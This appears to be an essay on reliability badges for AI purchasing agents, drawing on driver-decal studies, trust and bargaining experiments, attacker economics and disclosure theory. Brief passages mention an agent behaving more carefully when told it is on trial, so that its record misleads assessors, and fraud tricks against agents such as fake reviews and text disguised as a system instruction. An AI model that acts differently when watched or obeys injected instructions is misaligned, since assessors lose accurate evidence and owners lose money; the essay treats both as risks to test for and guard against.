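The survey found three incidents, as Jerry DeMarco of the local news site Daily Voice reported. In the one alleged case of targeting, a 17-year-old girl told police that a man posing as an officer had stopped her car, mentioned the sticker and asked for her phone number. The other two were decal thefts, and none of the three involved a physical attack. The survey couldn't show that the decals were harmless, because it covered less than a year and missed anything that teenagers didn't report. One of DeMarco's contacts also said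 that many police departments couldn't gather the data in time.

The fear that decals would make teen drivers targets reduced their use, even though there was little evidence for it. More than ten years after the law took effect, WHYY's *Many still unconvinced N.J. teen driver decals work* quoted families who would rather pay the $100 fine. One mother had made her first daughter use the decals because it was the law, and she assumed they were meant to make other drivers keep their distance. She later came to fear that they would make her daughter a target. When she learned that they were meant for the police, she became even surer that her children didn't need them. A retired police chief said that most people probably don't even notice the decals.

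An owner might likewise leave the badge off an ordering agent for fear of attracting cheats, whether or not the danger is real. Explaining to owners who is supposed to read the badge would help. DeMarco suggested replacing the public sticker with a registry that police could check on their in-car laptops. This has a drawback, since a parent and a teenager may share a car. A registry would suit agents better, because a bank could look up the exact deployment requesting a payment.

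### Learner plates and impatience

A mark can also make people treat a beginner worse. Stephens and Groeger (2014), in *Following slower drivers*, put people in a driving simulator behind a car that kept holding them up and sometimes had learner markings. When another road user forced the car to slow down or change course, people got angrier at the learner than at the unmarked driver, although neither was at fault. They also followed the learner more closely than the unmarked car, at a dangerous distance.

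In a second experiment, people were more patient with an ambulance than with an ordinary work van. Stephens and Groeger think that drivers excuse a vehicle with high status and blame one with low status. They measured drivers' reactions with anger ratings from 1 to 5, heart rate, speed and following distance, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Higher Status People Are Meaner Drivers*. People may tailgate more readily in a simulator than on a road because there are no real crashes.

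Drivers describe their own behaviour more favourably. In The AA's *Behaviours Around Learners* (2024), a survey of 11,272 members of the British motoring organisation, 89% said they leave more space behind a car with L plates, and 72% said they do the same for new drivers with P plates. Only 2% said they'd be more likely to tailgate a learner, but 14% admitted to being impatient and 25% said they'd be more likely to overtake.

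By contrast, CarExpert's *Stop bullying L platers says road safety body* reported an Australian survey in which 70% of high-school student drivers said that other drivers had tailgated them while they displayed L plates. Both surveys could be accurate. If 2% of drivers tailgate learners, a learner who has had 35 different cars behind them has about a 50% chance of having been tailgated at least once. But the students also drove slowly, and the survey can't separate the effect of the plates from the effect of slow driving, whereas the simulator could.

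The clerk could easily get impatient too. If the provisional agent asks her to repeat every part number and then takes a minute to reply, she may start skipping the check the badge was meant to encourage. The agent should ask her to check only details where a mistake would be serious, such as the quantity and the part number.

### What labels do to people's trust in AI

Someone who doubts an AI doesn't necessarily check its work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A badge might make a clerk more sceptical of an order without making her phone the factory and check it, which is the step that prevents the mistake.

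Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much people's opinions and behaviour can differ. They asked people to plan a trip with what seemed to be a chatbot but was actually a person typing. Before the chat, some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others read that it was modelled on a trained travel assistant or a shrewd executive. The people typing didn't know which description a participant had seen.

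The participants preferred the supposed beginners. They rated their willingness to keep using the bot at 4.25 out of 5 when it was described as low-competence and 3.42 when it was described as high-competence. They were also more willing to cooperate with it and help it. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to pleasant surprise, since the "toddler" turned out to be as good as a person. But they found no significant difference in the kinds of words participants used with beginners and experts.

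The clerk might similarly be nicer about a new agent's mistakes without catching more of them. The experiment also tested a false label. The "toddler" was a competent adult, who could pleasantly surprise people in a way that an agent that really garbled part numbers would not.

Labels can also distort people's ratings of today's language models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied the description of a model's abilities while controlling which model people actually used, and found that people's evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Star ratings from clerks would therefore partly reflect an agent's badge, so an assessor would do better to count wrong orders.

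#### A stated accuracy

A reliability tier is closer to a number than to a description like "toddler". Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested stated accuracy figures on 1,994 people. Participants guessed whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their dates again, then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and others got no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions.

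People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high, but they treated 60% and 70% much like no figure, and 90% much like 95%. If clerks do the same, a scale with five reliability tiers might work like one with two.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. After that, the model's stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer, down from about 6%. In a follow-up experiment, the model was right only 55% of the time in the first half, and people then no longer responded differently to stated accuracies of 60% and 90%.

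That suggests experience can correct a misleading badge. But the correction is far slower for agents that rarely make mistakes. If an agent's badge states a failure rate of 0.1% and its true rate is 1%, the clerk has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes in her first 50 orders. She would have to rely on the badge for a long time, and the assessor's large tests would be much better evidence than her own experience.

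The experiment predates the current generation of language models, but newer work suggests the same thing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted answers more than the AI's stated confidence did. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people notice whether a language model's answers are consistent more than whether they are correct. An agent that makes the same mistake in every order could therefore seem trustworthy for a long time.

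Making an AI system's stated accuracy easier to understand may not help much. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy...* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies can make stated accuracy clearer, but people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more sensibly or get better results.

#### General warnings

A "provisional" badge is a general warning, and such warnings tend to lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which people who saw hedged answers were less confident and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. If the badge makes the clerk doubt every order equally, she may delay the 98 correct ones and still not know which two to question.

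Labels that disclose only the use of AI have similar limits. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers showed an article to a representative sample of British adults and told half of them that AI had written it. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

A specific warning, such as "this agent sometimes confuses boxes with pieces", would be more useful. The clerk could then check one field of the order in a few seconds. The assessor can write such a warning only if the tests record what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, which is another reason to keep more than an overall score.

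### When a good badge makes people stop checking

The opposite danger is that the clerk sees "independently tested" and approves everything the agent sends. No study described here tested that exact badge, but experiments with AI advice show that people readily accept wrong answers.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. People who saw the AI's estimated probability instead recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. The differences between the types of support were not statistically significant, so the probabilities may not have helped.

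People still did better with the AI's help, getting between 53.5% and 60.5% of the answers right, compared with 24.6% on their own. Because they were so poor at the task, they also had little basis for overruling the AI. The clerk is in a better position than they were if she can see the factory's earlier orders, but in a similar one if she has only the email.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same imbalance on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but did not significantly raise it on the 76 it had got wrong. On those 76, people who saw the AI's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. The imbalance did not appear when people solved parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer.

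The distributor could use that last result by having its system ask the clerk, before showing her a large order, how many bearings she expects this factory to need. If she has just typed "400", she is much more likely to notice an order for 4,000.

A high tier could lead to more wrong deliveries than a low one. Suppose a provisional agent gets 2% of its orders wrong and the clerk, warned by the badge, catches 80% of the mistakes. Then 0.4% of its orders go out wrong. If a top-tier agent gets only 0.5% wrong but the clerk catches just 10% of those, 0.45% go out wrong. She saves a lot of time by checking less, which may well be worth the slight increase in wrong deliveries.

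The distributor can still show an agent's good results and decide in advance which checks a high tier removes. It could drop the phone call for a routine order but keep the automatic comparison with past quantities, which takes almost no effort. It could also have the clerk fully check one in every 50 top-tier orders, chosen at random, so that she stays in practice and the distributor finds out if the agent has got worse.

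### Which of these effects an AI agent's badge could have

The explanation that best fits the New Jersey evidence is that marked drivers drive more carefully, but it is also the hardest to apply to AI agents. A teenager may slow down because the neighbours can see the sticker, but printing "provisional" under an agent's emails doesn't change how carefully it reads, for example, a parts catalogue.

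The owner could also write the status into the agent's instructions and tell it to ask before any unusual order. That might well help, but the owner could give the same instruction without a public badge. Mentioning the trial could also make the agent's record misleading. If a model is more careful when told it is on trial, its record will overstate how reliable it will be after promotion. An assessor should therefore check whether the agent behaves differently when its instructions don't mention a trial.

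Social pressure could still work on the owner. The pump manufacturer may not want its suppliers to see a beginner's badge for a year, especially if large orders have to wait for a phone call while the badge is there, so it would have a reason to fix the agent and pay for a test. This is slower than a driver braking, because the owner isn't present when the agent writes each email. It also depends on the badge having practical consequences and on the owner being unable to remove it without passing the test. Nobody appears to have measured whether a public tier makes owners improve their agents.

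Limits are easier to enforce on agents than on drivers. Police see only a few of the teenagers who drive after curfew, whereas a bank can check every payment against the agent's limit. Enforcement adds little if nearly everyone already obeys, as in New Jersey, but even one payment in a thousand over the limit could be expensive.

A payment limit can't catch some mistakes, such as an order for the wrong seal, so the distributor still needs the clerk to take care. A badge that only marks the agent as a beginner probably won't get her to do that. She is more likely to take care if she has to type in the part number from the factory's last order before her screen will accept the new one.

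## Whether people and attackers take advantage of marked agents

Typing in the last part number helps the clerk catch mistakes that would waste an afternoon of her time, but some mistakes benefit her employer. Suppose the ordering agent offers €5.20 each for 4,000 bearings that the distributor sells at €4.80. If she doesn't point out the error, her employer earns an extra €1,600. A "provisional" badge might tempt her to say nothing, because a new agent may not notice that it overpaid. But the badge might instead deter her if she expects a person at the factory to check a new agent's orders.

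Most experiments on this question compare a counterpart labelled "AI" with one labelled "human". Only a couple of the driving studies told people that a machine was unreliable. The other experiments are still relevant, since anyone who reads "provisional agent" also learns that they are dealing with an AI, but they don't measure any additional effect of the word "provisional".

### Games for small sums of money

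In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. For *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 403 people play this game once, with either another person or an AI. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player who took everything earned 60 cents more than one who shared.

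When a person had trusted them, 75% of second players shared the points. When an AI had done the same, only 34% did.

The second players took advantage of the AI mainly when they could earn more by doing so. Before they chose, 83% of them expected the AI to cooperate, about the same as the 79% who expected it of a person, so distrust of machines doesn't explain their behavior. They also weren't just trying to beat a machine. In another game, people could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up some of their own money, and there they cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person (80% and 86%).

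In the last of the nine experiments, 43% of players returned a clear favour from a person and 22% returned one from an AI. Players who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person. The result also held in a repeat of the Trust game in which some players learned that the AI earned money for an institution. Such an AI is fairly similar to an agent that buys parts for a factory, although Karpus and colleagues point out that an institution differs from a particular person who loses out.

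The clerk has more reason to behave well than these players, who were anonymous and played once. She can be identified, she has a manager, and the customer may come back. But she might feel just as little guilt, and she can tell herself that the factory chose to use the agent.

Players in Japan treated the AI better than American players did. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with the AI and 66% shared with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with the AI and with people at almost identical rates. Japanese players who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale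 from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for American players who did the same.

The study can't rule out a modest penalty for AI in Japan, and the Japanese players took part in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. But it does show that the American result isn't universal, so a distributor in Osaka and one in Ohio might treat the same badge differently.

#### An 18% penalty in bargaining

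*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,234 participants. Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. Each player saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Nobody knew their own label, so those labelled "AI" had no reason to bargain differently.

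In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 72 pence a round and those labelled "Human" about 88 pence, so the "AI" label cost players about 18%. The difference was there from the first offer, when players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted on behalf of a person. The gap was 16.0 pence in the first case and 14.8 pence in the second, which is no clear difference. A seller might therefore not go easier on an agent just because it works for a small factory. (Whether that is fair to the factory is a separate question.)

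About 29% of the gap came from leaving "AI" players out of agreements and 71% from giving them less when they were included. But when two players made a deal without the third, those with an "AI" partner kept 5.37 points and those with a "human" partner kept 5.26, a difference that could easily be chance. These two-player deals are the part of the experiment most like the clerk's normal day, since she usually negotiates with one buyer at a time. The 18% figure is a better guide to a shortage, when two factories want the same bearings and an AI represents one of them.

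#### Labels that make people hold back

A label can also protect an agent. In the auction run by Ferraz and Houf, people bid less against an agent labeled "trained to play optimally". The labels "trained to imitate humans" and "an AI" had no detectable effect. Telling people that they faced or might face a human raised the median price by 6.7% of the prize's value.

The labels mainly changed how often people raised their bid when they were ahead, and did not change how often they responded when they were behind. People seem to have raised less often when ahead if their opponent might be an expert machine. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a worry about labelling an agent "provisional", which implies roughly the opposite of "trained to play optimally". If people hold back against an opponent that sounds skilled, they may bid more aggressively against one that sounds unskilled.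 This is a guess, because none of the bidders saw such a label.

Another experiment suggests that people currently assume AI agents have some skill. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* quotes the summary of a study in which people played a guessing game against other people and against language models. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so too, they all pick zero. People picked lower numbers against language models, mostly because more of them picked zero, and the researchers concluded that people expect such opponents to be rational and cooperative. A clerk who assumes that every buying agent knows the market price may not ask for a higher one, but she would have reason to doubt that assumption if the agent carried a beginner's badge.

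### Repeat business, group totals and experience

The penalty can disappear when people deal with an AI repeatedly and can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

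Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. The 85% was about eight percentage points higher than when people had the same chats with another person. This difference disappeared in the last few games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI than with each other. The experiment had no group of people who played each other without chatting, so it doesn't show whether people would have cooperated less with the AI in that case.

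The pay-offs help explain why exploitation was rare. A player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 7 points once. If the partner never cooperates again, the player gets 17 points instead of 30 in every later round. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so there are four later rounds on average, and the player loses 52 points to gain 7. The AI did punish betrayal for longer than people did.

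The clerk faces a similar calculation if the factory orders every month and finds out when it has been overcharged. Players in the game saw every betrayal immediately, but a factory whose agent overpays by 40 cents a bearing may never notice, and a clerk who sees a beginner's badge might suspect as much. The owner could fix this by having someone compare each month's prices with the previous month's and telling suppliers about the check.

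Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, also found that the label hardly mattered. Three people and a bot each decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before all four split it equally. The bot was labeled either "human" or "AI", and after each round players saw only the group's total. Among the 236 participants, any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than five tokens.

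People couldn't tell what the bot had done, so they had little reason to treat it differently. This would also apply to a buying group that sends a distributor one combined order for ten factories. It doesn't help the pump manufacturer much, because the clerk sees exactly what the manufacturer's agent offered.

Experience with a particular kind of partner may matter more than the first impression. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that people can come to favour AI partners that prove trustworthy. In the bargaining experiment, however, the disadvantage persisted over ten rounds, possibly because the "AI" players were ordinary people and their opponents had no better behaviour to discover. An agent can also be a popular partner without getting a good deal. For example, a distributor may like dealing with an agent because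 it pays promptly and never haggles.

*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved as usual when they only suspected it. Any rule that makes agents identify themselves would remove the uncertainty that seems to protect them.

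### Drivers and recognisable automated cars

Some drivers might cut in front of an automated car because they expect it to brake. If so, a visible mark on the car would make them do it more. Experiments on this have been small, and their results conflict.

*An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (Trende, Unni and colleagues, 2019) describes a small simulator study in which 17 drivers chose whether to merge in front of human-driven or highly automated cars. Under time pressure, they accepted the gap in front of an automated car more often. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that drivers in a hurry would exploit the car's defensive programming.

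A larger simulator trial found a much smaller effect. For the GATEway project in London, the transport research company TRL tested 60 drivers at a junction and on a dual carriageway. According to TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), drivers at the junction pulled into gaps of 4.42 seconds on average when 80% of the traffic was automated, and 4.62 seconds when 20% was. But it made no difference how easy the automated cars were to recognise, or whether the car that drivers pulled out in front of was automated.

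On the dual carriageway, drivers pulled out to overtake in front of a car coming up behind them in 9 of 120 drives when a person was driving that car, 15 of 120 when it was less obviously automated, and 21 of 120 when it was clearly automated. The increase looks like a response to the mark, but four drivers made nearly half of these manoeuvres, so TRL didn't have enough data to test the difference properly. The participants also rated themselves as patient and careful, and the people most likely to bully a driverless car may not volunteer for a road-safety study.

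#### A test with a sticker and a warning

The experiment that comes closest to testing a reliability label took place on a quiet road in the Netherlands. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 men drive their own cars near a test car. In some runs, the test car carried a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver drove it every time, but in those runs he held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were hard to see.

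Before each run, the participant waited at the roadside as the test car approached and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still pull out in front of it. The men lowered their hands significantly later when the car looked self-driving, which means they would accept a smaller gap. They also left less room when they moved back in after overtaking it, but they followed it at about the same distance whether or not it looked self-driving.

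Part-way through, the researchers gave each man a short text about the self-driving car. One version praised it as cautious and good at predicting what others would do. The other warned that it couldn't always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations. The average accepted gap shrank from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds after the praise but hardly changed after the warning, going from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds.

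This suggests that people are more likely to exploit a machine after reading praise of it but not after reading a warning about it. However, only eight men read the warning, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Soni and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker in which cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after reading negative information about such cars. In another study they cite, of ten drivers in China, those who believed in automated cars followed them more closely, while sceptics stayed further back.

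On this evidence, a "provisional" sign on a car would probably not encourage people to cut in, but the same should not be expected of a sign on an ordering agent. A driver who pulls out in front of an unreliable car could end up in hospital, so the sign gives him a selfish reason to be careful. A clerk makes money by taking advantage of an unreliable buyer, so a sign on the agent gives him a selfish reason to do it.

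#### Different countries and more experience

The effect of marking cars also varies by country. In *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024) used simulated motorway slip roads to compare how drivers in Germany and Britain responded to cars labelled as automated. The label didn't change how much room the British drivers left, but the Germans left significantly more in one of the two situations. Several earlier studies that Ehrhardt and colleagues review found no effect from such labels.

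However, an average effect of zero can hide differences in how people react. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants drove significantly differently among automated cars, but not all in the same way. If half of all clerks give a beginner agent a better price and half overcharge it, the average price might not change, but the factory's bill would depend on which clerk handles the order.

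People may also become less cautious around automated vehicles as they get used to them. Pedestrians and cyclists seem more cautious about crossing in front of a self-driving vehicle than an ordinary one, according to *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, an overview by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. But cyclists who had already met a self-driving shuttle, though they liked it better, were less inclined to give way to it. Most people in these driving experiments had little or no experience with driverless cars. San Francisco residents now see them every day, so the early results may understate how boldly people behave once they know the car will stop.

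### Attackers who choose their targets

Unlike the clerk, a fraudster would look for weak agents, and might send an ordering agent a fake invoice or pose as a supplier whose bank details have changed. Parents in New Jersey similarly feared that criminals would use decals to find teenage drivers. There was little evidence for that fear, but software could read thousands of agents' badges in a minute, and a criminal can't inspect cars that quickly.

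A simple example shows when marks help such an attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and an attack works 10% of the time on the weak half and 1% of the time on the strong half. A successful attack brings in €500, and each attempt costs €20.

An attack is profitable if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of trying, which is €20 here. Attacking a weak agent brings in €50 on average, for a profit of €30, while attacking a strong one brings in €5, for a loss of €15. An attacker who can't tell them apart succeeds 5.5% of the time on average and brings in €27.50 per attempt, for a profit of €7.50.

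Every agent is worth attacking when none are marked, but accurate marks leave only the weak ones worth attacking. The effect on total damage depends on how many attempts attackers can make.

| Situation | Attempts | Successful attacks | Owners' losses | Attackers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can try everyone once, no marks | 1,000 | 55 | €27,500 | €7,500 |
| Attackers can try everyone once, with marks | 500 | 50 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
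| Attackers can make 200 attempts, no marks | 200 | 11 | €5,500 | €1,500 |
| Attackers can make 200 attempts, with marks | 200 | 20 | €10,000 | €6,000 |

If attackers can try every agent, marks reduce total losses by about 9%, because attackers leave the strong agents alone. The owners of weak agents lose as much as before. If attempts are limited, for example because each one takes an hour of a person's time, marks nearly double total losses. In both cases attackers earn more, which may attract more of them.

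#### How much secrecy would help

Hiding the mark from strangers protects a weak agent only until an attacker first succeeds against it. If an attacker tries an agent at random and gets through, there is a 91% chance that the agent is weak, since weak agents account for 50 of every 55 successes. The attacker can then go back to the same agent, unless the owner has noticed and fixed the problem. The attacker can also sell the agent's address to others.

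However, attackers would learn less from a real mark than from the one in the example. A reliability tier for ordering bearings measures whether the agent gets part numbers and quantities right, which is weak evidence of whether it would fall for a fake invoice. The profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose leave out cybersecurity. Suppose that 60% of provisional agents and 40% of validated ones are weak against fraud. An attacker who picks only provisional agents would then succeed 6.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% without marks. With a limited number of attempts, losses would rise by about a sixth instead of nearly doubling. Validated agents would still be worth attacking, so they would lose most of the protection that a good badge gave them in the example.

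An assessor could make the tier more accurate by adding fraud tests, but that would help fraudsters as well as the clerk. Publishing only that an agent passed a minimum security standard, without a score, would at least avoid ranking agents for fraudsters.

### Whether weaker agents get worse deals

The example assumes that some agents are much easier to cheat than others. Experiments with simulated markets support the idea that agents vary a lot in quality, but they don't establish a figure as precise as tenfold.

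*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. In the larger version, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses. A customer's agent had to find a business with the right items and features at a low price, ask about anything missing from the listing, and pay.

When the search results were ideal, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers nearly the best outcome possible, but the small open model Qwen3-14b did badly. The researchers looked closely at several of its runs and saw it stop before paying, confuse its own role in the transaction, and buy far too much without comparing the options. It wasted the customer's money even without sellers cheating it.

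Better models had weaknesses too. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers using GPT-4o did 4.3% worse, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 did 65.4% worse. The agents tended to accept early proposals, and most contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. A supplier who knew this could answer first with a mediocre offer and often win the order. These models are no longer current, and today's best are much more capable, but a factory may well run a cheaper or older one.

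Agents can also concede too much when they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had language models from 2024 play the same games. Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same overall. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot to the other side, and the other models usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer but that others rejected more often.

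A sharp human trader might do very well against an agent that bargains like this. The experiment didn't test this, because people played only with people and models only with models. It does show that in a test where all the agents are equally generous, an agent that gives too much away can score as well as a tough one. Its owner will then discover the weakness only when it bargains with a real supplier. Anyone who assigns tiers should therefore include some simulated suppliers who try to overcharge.

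### Limits that make an attack unprofitable

A limit on what an agent can lose works whether or not strangers know it is weak. Suppose the owners of the weak agents in the example cap the loss at €100. Attacking one of them then costs €20 and has an expected gain of €10. Attacks on strong agents already lose money, so attackers have no profitable target, even if the weak agents are marked.

The highest safe spending limit is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, which is €200 for a weak agent and €2,000 for a strong one. This is a good reason, separate from the risk of honest mistakes, to let an agent spend more as it earns a better tier.

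An owner who puts a public beginner's badge on an agent should also lower its limit. At a cap of €300, an attacker who couldn't recognise the weak agents would gain €17.50 per attempt on average, less than the €20 each attempt costs. If the weak agents carried a badge, the attacker could pick only those and gain €30 per attempt.

The limit must cover the total that can be lost before a person checks the account. If orders are capped at €100 each but the agent will place five in a row for the same attacker, the attacker still gets €500. A daily limit, or a pause after the first payment to a new supplier, would prevent this.

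Falling costs are harder to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* includes tricks such as fake awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as a system instruction, all of which an AI could write for almost nothing. If an attempt costs €2 instead of €20, the safe limit for a weak agent falls from €200 to €20. Hardly any factory could use an agent with a limit that low. The owner would have to make attempts more expensive or less likely to succeed, for example by having the agent ignore suppliers whose identity it can't verify.

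The most practical limit for an ordering agent probably depends on who gets the money. A provisional agent could spend up to €2,000 with the six suppliers the factory already knows, and nothing with anyone else until a person approves. Its usual order of 400 bearings at €4.80 comes to €1,920, so normal business would continue. A fraudster who poses as a new supplier would get nothing, even if the agent believed the story. One who poses as an existing supplier would need to change the bank details, and the factory could require a phone call for that.

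None of this stops an approved supplier from overcharging a little, but a price rule would. If the agent can't accept a price more than 3% above the last one without asking, the clerk can overcharge it by at most about €58 on that order. The same rule would have stopped the offer of €5.20 for a €4.80 bearing, so she wouldn't have had to decide whether to be honest.

These limits protect the owner even if they are secret, but they only deter people who know about them. A badge that reads only "provisional" comes close to inviting fraud. If it instead reads "provisional: new suppliers and price rises need a person's approval", the fraudster can tell that an attempt will probably waste €20.

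## Whether marks can be gamed, and why anyone would show a poor one

A badge that states an agent's limits may deter a fraudster, but only if the pump manufacturer is willing to display it. The clerk would also learn from the badge that the agent is a beginner, which could lead to slower service or a worse price. The manufacturer could avoid that by leaving the badge off or by claiming a better tier than the agent has earned.

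### Why a mediocre agent might show its mark

Suppose four factories buy from the distributor through agents that get 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of their orders wrong. Each wrong order costs the distributor €100, so the distributor adds €1 to the price of each order for every percentage point of expected mistakes. If no agent shows a mark, the distributor can't tell them apart and charges them all the average, an extra €3.75 per order.

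The owners of the two best agents can pay less by showing their results. Once they do, the agents whose results are still hidden are worse on average, which gives the owner of the next-best agent a reason to show theirs too.

| Agents that show no mark | Charge for a silent agent | Who would pay less by showing a mark |
|---|---|---|
| All four | €3.75 | The owners of the 1% and 2% agents |
| The 4% and 8% agents | €6 | The owner of the 4% agent |
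| The 8% agent | €8 | Nobody |

Only the worst agent stays silent, so the distributor can infer that a silent agent is the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If it held for AI agents, no law would be needed to make owners display a tier, because even those with poor marks would show them to avoid looking worse.

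The argument holds only if marks cost little and nobody can fake them. If testing and displaying a result cost €2.50 per order, the owner of the 4% agent would stay silent, since the mark would save only €2. The owner also has to know how good the agent is. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) discuss earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid measuring quality so that nobody can ask them for the result. Their paper, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tests another of the argument's conditions, that buyers treat silence as bad news.

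### What people make of silence

Jin and colleagues had 324 people play a game in pairs. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but couldn't lie about it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

By the unravelling argument, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 when they hear nothing. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. They were right to, because receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Receivers knew that almost nobody reveals a 1, but they underestimated how many people reveal a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3.

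The clerk could make the same mistake. If she assumes an unmarked agent gets 3% of its orders wrong, the owners of the 4% and 8% agents both do better by leaving them unmarked, and those two agents average 6%, twice what she assumed.

Experience corrected the receivers only when players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Under those conditions, behaviour reached the predicted outcome over 45 rounds. Switching roles without that feedback wasn't enough, and neither was telling players late in the session how often people revealed each number. A clerk gets much weaker feedback, because even if she notices a wrong order, she has to remember that the agent had no badge and connect the two.

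Her company's software could do this for her by labeling the agent "no mark: treat as untested" and holding its large orders until she confirms them. An article on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence", and a fixed rule for unmarked agents would do that without requiring anyone to infer what a missing mark means.

The best sellers may also stay silent. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants, found that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grade, while the weaker As and better Bs tended to. The researchers think the best restaurants left the card out to show that they didn't need it. A famous manufacturer might leave a badge off its ordering agent for the same reason, and the clerk would have to guess whether an unmarked agent was excellent or terrible.

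One solution is for someone other than the owner to display the mark. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A separate alert for restaurants with serious problems reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. This is some of the better evidence that a public mark can make owners improve, although a restaurant can clean its kitchen more easily than a factory can fix a model it rents. A registry of agents could similarly publish every result, so that owners couldn't leave out the poor ones.

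### A bad agent with a new name

An owner can also retire an agent with a bad record and register it again under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes how this affects a market.

In the model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When players can't change their names, cooperation can last because everyone can see who cheated and punish them in the next round. A cheat gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 in the next round, so anyone with at least an even chance of still playing then gains nothing overall by cheating.

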